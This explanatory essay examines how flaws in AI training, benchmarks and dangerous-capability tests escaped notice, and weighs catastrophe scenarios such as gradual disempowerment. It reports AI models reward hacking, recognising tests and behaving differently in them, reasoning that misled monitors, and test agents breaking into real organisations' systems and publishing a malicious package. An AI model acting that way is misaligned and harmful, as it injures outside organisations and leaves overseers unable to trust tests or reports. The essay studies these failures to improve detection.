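Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 algorithms that people had campaigned to stop. Organisations had dropped 24 of them by then, some within hours of the harm coming to light and others only after years. An American eating disorder charity's chatbot came under pressure after activists posted its harmful advice on social media. A screenshot is enough to expose advice like that, but a disabled person in Arkansas could see only that their own hours of care had been cut, not that the software was miscalculating the needs of hundreds of others.

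Collections of this kind can include only harms that somebody has noticed. Hoffmann drew on the AI Incident Database, a public archive of more than 1,200 harmful events and near misses, most of which come from news reports. She warns that the archive over-represents events that attract attention. When students learn less because they rely on AI, or people's friendships suffer because they confide in a chatbot, there is rarely a single event for a journalist to report. The slower harms in this section would therefore be largely missing from the archive even if they were common.

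## How have AI developers missed flaws in their own training and tests?

AI developers do much of their safety work before release, when the public and journalists can't check it. They train models on people's preferences, read the models' reasoning and test them for dangerous abilities. Any of these steps can be flawed. A flaw in a test is especially awkward because the developer relies on the test to find other flaws.

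### A reversed sign

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI, is an early example of training a language model on human judgements. People judged samples of the model's writing, a second model learned to predict their judgements, and training made highly rated writing more likely. A penalty stopped the model from drifting too far from natural language. In simplified form, training maximised

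r − βK

where r is the predicted rating, K measures how far the model has moved from its original way of writing, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

A change to a language model's training code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, because the reward included a penalty for departing from natural language. But the same bug reversed the sign of the penalty a second time, so the penalty still worked. The model therefore learned to write fluent text that people would rate poorly. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote only that, even when the prompt was innocent.

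The researchers were asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only when the run had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that raters should be able to stop a run, as workers in Toyota's factories can stop the production line by pulling a cord. Without a way to stop the run, a rater who saw the explicit text could only give it a low rating, and the bug caused the model to be rewarded for low-rated text.

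Anyone who read a page of that output would have known something was wrong, but another flaw in the same project looked like success. The team also trained a model to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, and raters preferred its summaries to those written by people 84% of the time for news and 96% of the time for Reddit. But the model was mostly copying whole sentences, which it did 98% of the time for news and 71% for Reddit. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters mainly checked for copying because it was quick, and the researchers admit that they failed to detect this. The ratings were a proxy for good summaries, and copying was an easy way to raise them. Copying did have an advantage in accuracy. When the researchers checked 30 news summaries from each model, 29 from the copying model were accurate, compared with 19 from a model trained on human-written examples.

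### Scoring the reasoning by mistake

A model's written reasoning helps developers detect deception only if it is honest. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while still misbehaving. Anthropic therefore tries to keep the reasoning hidden from the code that assigns rewards.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed that a technical error had let the reward code see the model's reasoning in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a task). These episodes involved office work, operating a computer through its screen, and some science and mathematics. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

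Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. The model solved mathematics problems just as well when researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so it was probably not hiding information in its choice of words on those problems. But in a test of whether models can carry out a secret task unnoticed, it succeeded in about 3.8% of cases with long reasoning, up from about zero for earlier models. Anthropic considers this a modest but notable improvement in the model's control over what its reasoning reveals. Mythos Preview was also much more capable in general, so the error may not have caused the increase. Anthropic would have to train a second copy without the error to find out.

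Outside researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the error should have been easy to catch. Redwood estimates that someone could have found it in a few hours by reading what the reward code received in 100 random episodes. Its paper *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* also points out that Anthropic had already reported a separate, much smaller error of the same kind in Opus 4.6. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, a model's written reasoning.)

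If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that a random sample of 100 contains no faulty ones is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. But checking a sample works only if the reviewer knows that the reasoning should not be there. A sample of 100 would also have missed the smaller error at least 99% of the time, because it affected fewer than one episode in 10,000. A 95% chance of catching that error would require checking about 30,000 episodes or more.

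Redwood Research says its account of what went wrong inside Anthropic is speculation. It also notes that Anthropic's case for the model's safety did not depend much on reading the model's reasoning, so the company may have taken more care elsewhere.

### Flawed training tasks

Anthropic traced the error to several misconfigurations in the software behind its training environments. Each environment consists of a task and a way of scoring it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that by spring the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of them. Some tasks were broken, and others allowed reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task.

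Automated monitors had already flagged some of the faulty environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false positives. Anthropic had also tested a key part of its monitoring on known examples of reward hacking, and it reliably caught about 90% of them. One example it missed was a wrong answer stated so confidently that an automated grader accepted it. The 90% figure is weak evidence of how well the monitoring would catch tricks nobody has discovered, because the researchers could not include those in the test.

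Anthropic caught some reward hacking much sooner. In February it noticed that Mythos Preview was leaving notes for "the reviewer" even in tasks that didn't mention one, and adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. It discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version of the model. The notes were strange enough to stand out, and the company was already looking for reward hacking.

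To see how much flawed training tasks could matter, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed reward hacking. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations. The experiment shows that training on many flawed tasks can make a model behave dangerously, but it does not show how much harm flawed tasks do when mixed with mostly sound ones.

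### Benchmarks with wrong answers

Developers also rely on benchmarks, fixed sets of problems for measuring what models can do. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real programming problems, each with automated tests to check a model's solution. OpenAI created it in 2024 because the original SWE-bench had unclear instructions and tests that rejected correct solutions. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept the 500 that seemed sound.

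In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from a coding benchmark that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently. According to OpenAI, the model tried each problem 64 times, and at least six engineers then reviewed each one. At least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The share in the full benchmark is probably lower because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, but it is at least 16%.

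Such flaws become noticeable only as models improve, as an invented example shows. Suppose the tests for 16 of every 100 problems reject every correct solution. A model that can solve half the problems will score 42%, and only 8 of its 58 failures will be correct solutions that the tests rejected. A model that can solve 95% will score about 80%, and about 15 of its 20 failures will be correct solutions. A weaker model's genuine failures hide the false ones, much as ordinary heart attacks hide those caused by a drug.

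OpenAI also found that the training data of leading models included some of the problems. A model that has memorised the original solution can pass a test that rejects all other correct solutions, so the benchmark could favour memorisation over skill. OpenAI recommended replacing the benchmark with SWE-bench Pro. NeuronFeed reports that OpenAI later found serious flaws in about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks.

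FrontierMath had even more errors, although expert mathematicians had written and vetted its problems. In May 2026 its publisher, the research organisation Epoch AI, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June, and according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* it addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru. Most of the problems had been in the benchmark for over a year.

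Epoch AI keeps most of the problems unpublished, which helps stop models from learning the answers in training but also means fewer people can spot mistakes. SWE-bench's problems are public, so anyone can inspect them, but they can also end up in a model's training data.

A wrong answer key can cause harm indirectly, because developers use test results to judge what safeguards a model needs. A test that marks correct answers wrong makes a model look less capable than it is, so developers may give it too few safeguards.

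### Tests that reached real organisations

Some tests of dangerous abilities have caused harm. In a "capture the flag" exercise, a model tries to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Developers use such exercises to find out how much damage a hacker could do with the model. They switch off many of the public version's safeguards, so safety depends heavily on keeping the practice network separate from the internet.

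During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had therefore detected the attack at least four days before OpenAI traced it to its test.

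METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. It also reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, so even a developer that reads every transcript may get a false picture of what happened.

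OpenAI announced its agents' role on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching the records of its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that by the end of the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest in April, in which Claude models had gained access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with the outside company that built the tests.

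Anthropic informed the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. In a letter released by the Office of Representative Casar, members of Congress called it troubling that the earliest known incident had gone undetected for about three months.

Anthropic already had the evidence in its files, but it involved only six of the 141,006 test runs the company searched. Anthropic acknowledged in August that it had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, and only after the tests had run. A company that randomly checks 1% of its transcripts has about a 6% chance of picking at least one of six bad ones. Checking 10% raises the chance to 47%, but the reviewer must still recognise the problem.

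Even the full search in July missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access by mistake. Anthropic's staff came across them in August while preparing files for METR and found a fourth incident, which had happened in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September, together with the results of a much wider search. Automated filters went through 481 million transcripts, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million they flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

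Anthropic also found that Claude's reasoning can mislead an automated reviewer. In one of the three incidents disclosed in July, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, they missed this case because the reasoning led them to classify the model's actions as having no real consequences.

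Anthropic's investigators made a similar mistake. In July they described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models appeared to believe the systems they attacked were part of the exercise. They then reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In September Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless. It regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

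Anthropic found the three incidents within two days of starting to look but took another six weeks to revise its explanation of them. The explanation matters because sealing the test network would prevent the same accident but would not change a model's willingness to do harm to finish a task. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed how serious this problem was. None had combined a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution with conflicting signs about whether the target was real.

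OpenAI's disclosure had prompted Anthropic's search, and other organisations reported on their own tests in the following weeks. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. At the end of August, METR (2026) wrote that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

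The table compares how long these flaws lasted, counting from the first known incident. Nobody has shown that the training errors or benchmark flaws injured anyone, so those are counted from when the flaw was first present. For comparison, OpenAI recognised the problem with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o within about three days, helped by user complaints.

| Flaw or incident | Start | Discovery | Disclosure | Who found it |
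|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed sign in preference training | During one training run, by 2019 | End of the run | September 2019 | The OpenAI researchers |
| Reward code could see the reasoning | Training of Claude Opus 4.6 or earlier | By April 2026 | April 2026 | Anthropic |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2024 | By February 2026 | February 2026 | OpenAI, which created the benchmark |
| FrontierMath | February 2025 for most problems; June 2025 for the hardest | By May 2026 | May 2026; corrected in June | Epoch AI, with the help of AI |
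| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | By 16 July; traced to OpenAI's agents on 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Three incidents in Anthropic's tests | April 2026 for the earliest | 24 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Fourth incident in Anthropic's tests | January 2026 | August 2026 | 9 September 2026 | Anthropic, while preparing files for METR |

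## How does AI differ from other technologies, and could such an accident become a catastrophe?

Anthropic took two days to find three break-ins in its stored test records. The doctors who traced a rare cancer to DES, by contrast, had to find out what women had taken in pregnancies many years earlier. Detailed records are one of several features that set AI apart from the drugs, chemicals and social programmes in the earlier cases. Some of these features make flaws easier to find and remove, and others make them harder.

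| | Drug | Persistent chemical | Social programme | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of spread | Years, after trials and approval | Years to decades | Slow if it needs staff, faster if it is only advice | As little as two months to reach 100 million users |
| Ability to withdraw | Weeks to years, depending on the country | Production can stop, but the chemical stays | Easy to end, though advice lingers in old books | Days if the developer runs it; impossible for downloaded copies |
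| Records of use | Prescriptions, scattered and often lost | Almost none for individuals | Good in trials, poor for advice | Detailed logs if the developer runs it; none for downloaded copies |
| Shared failure | Same molecule, but people react differently | Same chemical everywhere | Varies with staff and place | Identical copies, and rival models may share a flaw |
| Breadth of purpose | A few medical uses | A range of industrial uses | Usually one aim | Almost anything people do with words or computers |
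| Entrenchment | Usually low if there are alternatives | High once industries rely on it | Usually low | Low for many users so far, but it could become high |

### The comparison row by row

ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). If a harm takes longer than that to appear, all of these people will have started using the product before anyone suffers it. But people can use a product without depending on it. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, yet it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are two years old, but the distinction still matters. The number of users is the right measure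 of exposure to a single dangerous answer, which can hurt someone who uses a chatbot once, but not of exposure to losing a skill, which takes many hours of use.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for everyone at once, as OpenAI did when it took about a day to undo its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. But some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download. They can't recall those copies, so they can't fix a flaw in a widely downloaded model by rolling it back. Kapoor and Narayanan write in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, that these open-weight models are only months behind the most capable closed ones.

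Logs can show what a model wrote, when, and which version wrote it. No drug regulator has had information this complete about how people use a medicine. But the logs cover only the conversations. A chatbot's record of helping a student with homework doesn't include the exam result, and its record of someone confiding in it every night doesn't show whether they have stopped seeing their friends.

People who rely on the same AI model can all make the same mistake. Suppose that 1,000 loan officers each have an independent 1% chance of misjudging a certain kind of application. On average, ten will get it wrong, and the chance that 30 or more will is below one in a million. Now suppose that all 1,000 follow the advice of one model, and there is a 1% chance that the model has a flaw that makes it misjudge every such application. The expected number of mistakes is still ten, but there is a 1% chance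 of 1,000 mistakes at once. However, a developer who finds the flaw can correct it for all 1,000 officers with one update, which is much quicker than retraining them.

AI has so many uses that it is hard to decide what to test, whereas someone testing a sleeping pill knows that patients will take it at bedtime. Narayanan and Kapoor describe two failures that seem obvious in hindsight. The early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved bizarrely in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected anyone to exchange more than a handful of messages with it. Google seems to have released its Gemini image generator without testing it on historical figures.

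Bangladeshi families could not do without their wells, but most people could still go a week without a chatbot. This may change as organisations rebuild their work around AI. Critch and Russell compare the danger to ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up protecting the trees. If AI reaches that stage and every version has the same flaw, restoring an old version within a day will be of little use, and people will no longer be able to switch the system off. This is the Collingridge dilemma again, and it could arise sooner than it did with the wells if businesses adopt AI faster than villages adopted pumps.

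### Versions that disappear before the harm does

Developers replace their models so often that a slow harm can appear after the version that caused it is gone. OpenAI was updating GPT-4o every few months in 2025. Suppose each version of a chatbot lasts six months, and one of them raises its users' risk of depression three years later. By the time the first users become ill, the company will have released six more versions. It will have already retired the harmful one, so there will be nothing to withdraw. People who kept using the chatbot will also have used all the later versions, so nobody can easily tell which one hurt them.

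Frequent replacement also has advantages. It limits how long people are exposed to any one flaw, and it lets researchers compare people who joined while the flawed version was running with people who joined just after its replacement, since the two groups would otherwise be similar. If the background rate of depression is 1% and the flaw raises the risk by a fifth, they would need about 45,000 people in each group, which a popular chatbot can gain in days. But they would have to know who became depressed years later, and the company would have to keep the dates and the old model for that long. The comparison would also fail if the replacement had the same flaw, because it would affect both groups equally.

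### Models that recognise a test

A language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, so it may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. A drug, by contrast, works the same way in a trial as in a patient's home, at least chemically. The nearest precedent is Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model can recognise tests without being designed to, because it has learned from a huge amount of text what exam questions and staged dilemmas look like.

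In 2025 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims). Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *EvalDetectBench*, along with Anthropic's finding that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. The true rates of recognition could be higher, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time.

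Li and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, therefore asked models directly. They collected 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed each record to a model and asked it up to five questions, such as whether the user seemed to have a genuine need. Each record's score, between 0 and 1, was the share of answers that pointed to a test. Because some questions worked well for one model and badly for another, they chose the best set of questions for each model.

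They measured success by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The twelve models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. For each of the three companies with closed models, the newest release did best. OpenAI's models, for example, rose from 0.78 to 0.83. The best result on an earlier benchmark, from 2025, was 0.83, but that benchmark used different records, so the comparison within each company is better evidence that the ability is growing.

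These figures measure what models can do when asked, not what they do unprompted. The question may itself make a model suspicious, and Li and colleagues could not check whether the models answered honestly. Their real conversations came from public collections and may differ from a company's actual traffic. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports results obtained without asking the models anything. Probes of the internal activations of six open-weight models could separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 for every model. The models came from four different families, so switching to another developer's model would not necessarily avoid the problem.

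A model's ability to tell tests from real conversations can distort test results. Suppose that the model scores each conversation by how much it looks like a test, and that the scores for tests and for real conversations follow two bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 0.89 puts the centres of the curves about 1.7 standard deviations apart. Suppose also that the model misbehaves only when a conversation looks more natural than 95% of tests. That condition holds in 5% of tests but in about 54% of real conversations, so misbehaviour will be about 11 times as common in use as in testing.

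If the model misbehaves every time it takes a conversation to be real, 5% of tests will reveal it, and no developer could miss that. But if it misbehaves in only one in 1,000 of these conversations, there is a 61% chance that 10,000 tests will show no failures. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of 3 failures in 10,000, even though the true rate in use is more than 5 in 10,000. At their present level of ability, models could make tests misleading about rare failures, but they could hardly hide a common one this way.

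This example assumes that the model acts on its suspicions. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering the internal activations linked to recognising a test changed the models' safety-related behaviour, so recognition and behaviour are connected in at least some models. A model may also behave worse in a test than in real use because it thinks nothing is at stake, as Claude Mythos 5 may have done when it attacked real systems during a test.

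Testing a new model on real past conversations, as OpenAI does, should make it harder for the model to recognise the tests. Li and colleagues found that such conversations kept traces of the model that originally took part in them. Even after a new model rewrote several of the latest messages, the identity of the original model explained 8 to 11% of the variation in how much a conversation looked like a test. The researchers recommend using conversations from the same family of models, as OpenAI already does.

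### What a catastrophe would require

All the accidents in the earlier cases left most of the world able to recover. For an accident to become a catastrophe, meaning harm from which society as a whole could not recover, three conditions would probably have to hold:

- **Wide reach.** The project affects nearly everyone, or something on which nearly everyone depends.
- **Late harm.** The latency is longer than the time in which people can still withdraw the project.
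- **No refuge.** No unaffected part of the world is large and strong enough to help the rest recover.

Detection and response also take time, so an accident can become irreversible even if its latency is fairly short. Suppose a society can easily give up a new technology during its first eight years, but depends on it after that. If the latency is two years, the detection lag five and the response lag three, the society acts in year ten, which is too late. Better monitoring could cut the detection lag to two years, so that the society acts in year seven. But if the latency alone were nine years, even perfect monitoring would not help, and people could avoid the harm only by predicting it.

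Places that the project has not reached also serve as a comparison group. In the Chinese study of AI and homework, researchers could still compare students who used AI with the minority who avoided it. If everyone had used it, the researchers could have compared them only with old exam results. A project that reaches everyone therefore delays the discovery of flaws, as well as making recovery harder.

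Chlorofluorocarbons came closest to meeting the conditions. They spread through the whole atmosphere, and every country depended on the same ozone layer. But chemists predicted the harm before it appeared, and industry could replace the chemicals in time to avert a catastrophe. The harm from DES took 15 years or more to appear, but most pregnant women never took it, and doctors could stop prescribing it immediately.

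### Gradual disempowerment

The most developed argument that AI could meet all three conditions does not involve a sudden disaster. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies bit by bit, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests reasonably well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
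2. People keep them in line partly by voting and choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because these institutions need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
3. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, institutions will need people less and have less reason to serve them.
4. The losses reinforce each other. Companies that earn money from AI can use it to influence laws and public opinion, which lets them replace more people.
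5. In the end, people may be unable to influence what happens to them, or even to secure food and land.

Kulveit and colleagues compare the future state to governments that are funded by oil revenue and are less responsive to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. If both shares fell towards zero, the economy could keep growing while producing less and less that people wanted.

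This accident would be unusual because no single product would need to have a flaw. Each company might release a helpful product that worked as planned. Under Critch and Russell's classification, it would count as diffusion of responsibility, because no one group would be accountable for the result. They tell a similar story, in which software that helps managers make decisions ends up running whole companies. At first, the quality of life improves in almost every country. The automated companies then come to trade mainly with each other, and by the time people agree that this is harming them, they rely on the companies for their basic needs.

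If the argument is right, all three conditions could be met. Competition would spread AI widely, because a company that insisted on close human supervision would fall behind its rivals. Withdrawing would become harder as the harm grew, since workers who are no longer needed can't strike and governments that don't need their taxes can more easily ignore them. Economic growth, the usual proxy for a country's success, would look excellent. A country that refused to take part might keep control of its own affairs, but Kulveit and colleagues expect it to be poorer and weaker than the others, so it might not be able to help them recover.

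They admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for preventing this. One reason is that common remedies can shift the problem elsewhere. For example, if governments tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, citizens depend entirely on the state instead of on employers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) suggests that society would have to do much of the work of preventing a gradual loss of control, by managing how AI is adopted and making sure people's needs are met.

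The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that people will not resist effectively. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the Czech philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow the process. In his view, they show a society moving towards disaster without meaningful opposition, although new technologies have often provoked conflict. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. Merton made a similar point in 1936 about predicted outcomes that people act to prevent.

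Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they argue that AI companies would use their wealth to shape politics and that governments with AI could predict and prevent protests. However, companies and governments would have those powers only late in the process. While employers and governments still need people, strikes and elections keep most of their force, and Kulveit and colleagues don't show that people would wait until it was too late to use them. Jedlička doesn't show that resistance would succeed, either. He thinks the conflict over AI could itself be the greatest disruption, and that it might begin before the technology is powerful enough to justify the fears. His objection makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but it doesn't make the future look safe.

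### Flaws passed on to successors

Developers increasingly use AI to build and check AI. If a model helps make its successor, it could pass on a flaw, and replacing the old version would no longer remove that flaw. A model could pass on a flaw in at least three ways.

The simplest way a model and its successor can come to share a flaw is by going through the same faulty training process. This has already happened without AI contributing to it, when a single error gave Anthropic's reward code access to the reasoning of three successive models. A model could also judge its successor's answers during training and reward the mistakes it would make itself.

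A flaw could also pass between models when one writes training data for another. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and their colleagues showed that this can happen even when the data looks meaningless. They told a model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second copy of the original model on those lists. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different origins, so the danger is greater among one company's models than between rivals' models.

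A flaw is more likely to survive through several generations of AI models if the checks on each generation are similar. Suppose every new model inherits the flaw unless a test catches it, and each test has a 90% chance of doing so. If the tests are independent, the chance that the flaw gets through five generations is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If the developer uses the same test each time, and that test either always catches the flaw or always misses it, the chance is still 10%. A test that an earlier model designed or graded may be closer to the second case, because that model could have the same blind spot as its successor.

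Rolling back does not help if all the earlier versions have the flaw too. The developer might have to go back several generations and repeat the work.

A flaw passed from one model to the next meets the condition of late harm if it does no damage until models are more capable or have more responsibility. Whether it meets the other two conditions is less clear. Other developers' models would be a safe alternative unless they shared the flaw, perhaps because they had trained on the same model's output. The flaw would also have to be serious, and most traits that a model could pass on are probably as harmless as a fondness for owls. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that a dangerous flaw has survived several generations of commercial models, so its likelihood is unknown.

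### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think people will have much more time to correct mistakes than these scenarios suggest. They expect AI to change society as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. They distinguish between inventing a new method, developing products that use it, and getting people to adopt those products. Even if invention is fast, adoption has to wait for organisations to change how they work. Factories had electric power for decades before it made them much more productive, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and give workers different tasks.

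They argue that concern about safety slows adoption further in high-risk work. An AI system has to prove itself on less important tasks before anyone trusts it with critical ones, and one that takes instructions too literally will fail early. If a robot steals paper clips because someone told it to fetch them as fast as possible, its owner will switch it off long before it is running a factory. They trust market forces and regulation together to deal with most accidents. They note that Waymo, the self-driving car company with the best safety record, also became the most successful, while two of its more careless competitors closed or sold their operations.

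Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor want research to do the same for misalignment. In the meantime, they would prioritize resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. For example, the internet survived early computer worms because companies learned to find and patch weaknesses, without anyone having to restrict access to computers.

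The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims, including that adoption will be slow, that the speed of progress is limited and that speculative risks deserve low priority. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains that people who expect rapid adoption consider past technologies a poor guide, because an advanced AI system could adapt to each organisation and solve the problems that delay its own use. The same paper finds that the evidence so far fits both views, since people have taken up chatbots at record speed but the effects on the wider economy have been hard to see.

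Even if AI adoption takes decades, the slow pace helps only if somebody recognises the harm before adoption is complete. Asbestos and leaded petrol were normal technologies that spread over decades, and both harmed people for most of that time. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge part of this problem when they write that market forces worked for self-driving cars because it is fairly easy to blame a crash on the car. Market forces have worked badly for social media, where researchers still disagree about how much harm the products do. An AI product that slowly makes its users anxious or less skilled would be much more like social media than like a self-driving car.

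Their argument about gradually earned trust also depends on tests that predict how a system will behave later, which is less certain if models can recognise when they are being tested. It also assumes that most of the risk comes from using AI rather than developing it. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test, before any customer had relied on them.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow for some exceptions. Adoption could be reckless during an arms race, or an AI agent that controlled nearly every consumer device could destroy data on a huge scale. They would address the second danger by preventing any one company from becoming so dominant. A variety of competing models would reduce shared failures, provided that the models didn't all have the same flaw. But one way to get that variety is to let people download and run models themselves, and then nobody could withdraw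 a flawed model or consult its logs. Resilience is worth having under either view, since it is the only protection against a flaw that nobody has found. Its main weakness is that recovery requires something to survive intact, and nothing would in a catastrophe of the kind described above.

### The objection from safety scientists

Some researchers who study industrial accidents think discussing such catastrophes is a distraction. Kroll and colleagues reject questions about the risks of hypothetical future inventions, especially when they draw attention away from how harm arises in real systems. They consider today's AI neither very novel nor especially hard to assess. In their view, safety depends on how a model, its users and the organisations around them interact, so nobody can judge a model's safety by examining the model alone. Judging a model that does not exist would make even less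 sense, because it has no users, managers or procedures to examine.

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) examines how Dutch authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of software that classified people by risk. Many families fell into debt, and some lost their homes. Dobbe uses a method from safety engineering to check whether the controller of a process has a goal that includes safety limits, can affect the process, can observe the results, and has an accurate model of how the process works. The fraud system could affect families, but it used improper information about them, could not detect what false accusations did to them, and had no limits to prevent such accusations. A more accurate algorithm would have accused fewer innocent people, but it would have left those it did accuse just as unprotected.

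The objection is a strong argument about priorities, because the families' losses were real and an analysis like Dobbe's might have prevented them, but it is a weaker reason to ignore the future. Safety engineers themselves look for dangerous states that a system has never been in, preferably before anyone builds it. If a harm appears only after people can no longer withdraw its cause, a real case to study will come too late to help them prevent it.

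Molina and Rowland's warning about chlorofluorocarbons was also a forecast of something nobody had seen, but it rested on measured quantities and known reactions, and other scientists could check each step. The argument for gradual disempowerment has no comparable measurements yet, though Kulveit and colleagues propose some, such as AI's share of national income and the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes. If labour's share of income stayed near 60% while AI did more and more of the work, their argument would look much weaker. A steep and lasting fall would support its first steps, but would not show that people had lost the power to respond.

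## What finds flaws sooner, and when is caution worth its cost?

Scientists can seldom predict a flaw as precisely as Molina and Rowland did. Usually someone has to find it, and what helps them find it sooner depends on why it has gone unnoticed. A comparison group is of little use when a company's engineers are afraid to report a mistake. A confidential hotline might help there, but it can't reveal a 5% rise in heart attacks, because no caller would know about it.

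### Leaving some people out at random

Once everyone uses a product, there are no non-users left to compare them with. A staged release can provide a comparison group if chance decides who gets the product first. In 1986 The Gambia began adding hepatitis B vaccine to its routine infant vaccinations, one vaccination team at a time in random order, over about four years. Decades later, researchers could compare rates of liver cancer, which the virus can cause, between people who had received the vaccine as infants and those who had not. The same comparison could reveal an unexpected harm. When a programme has to expand gradually anyway, choosing the order at random doesn't increase the average wait.

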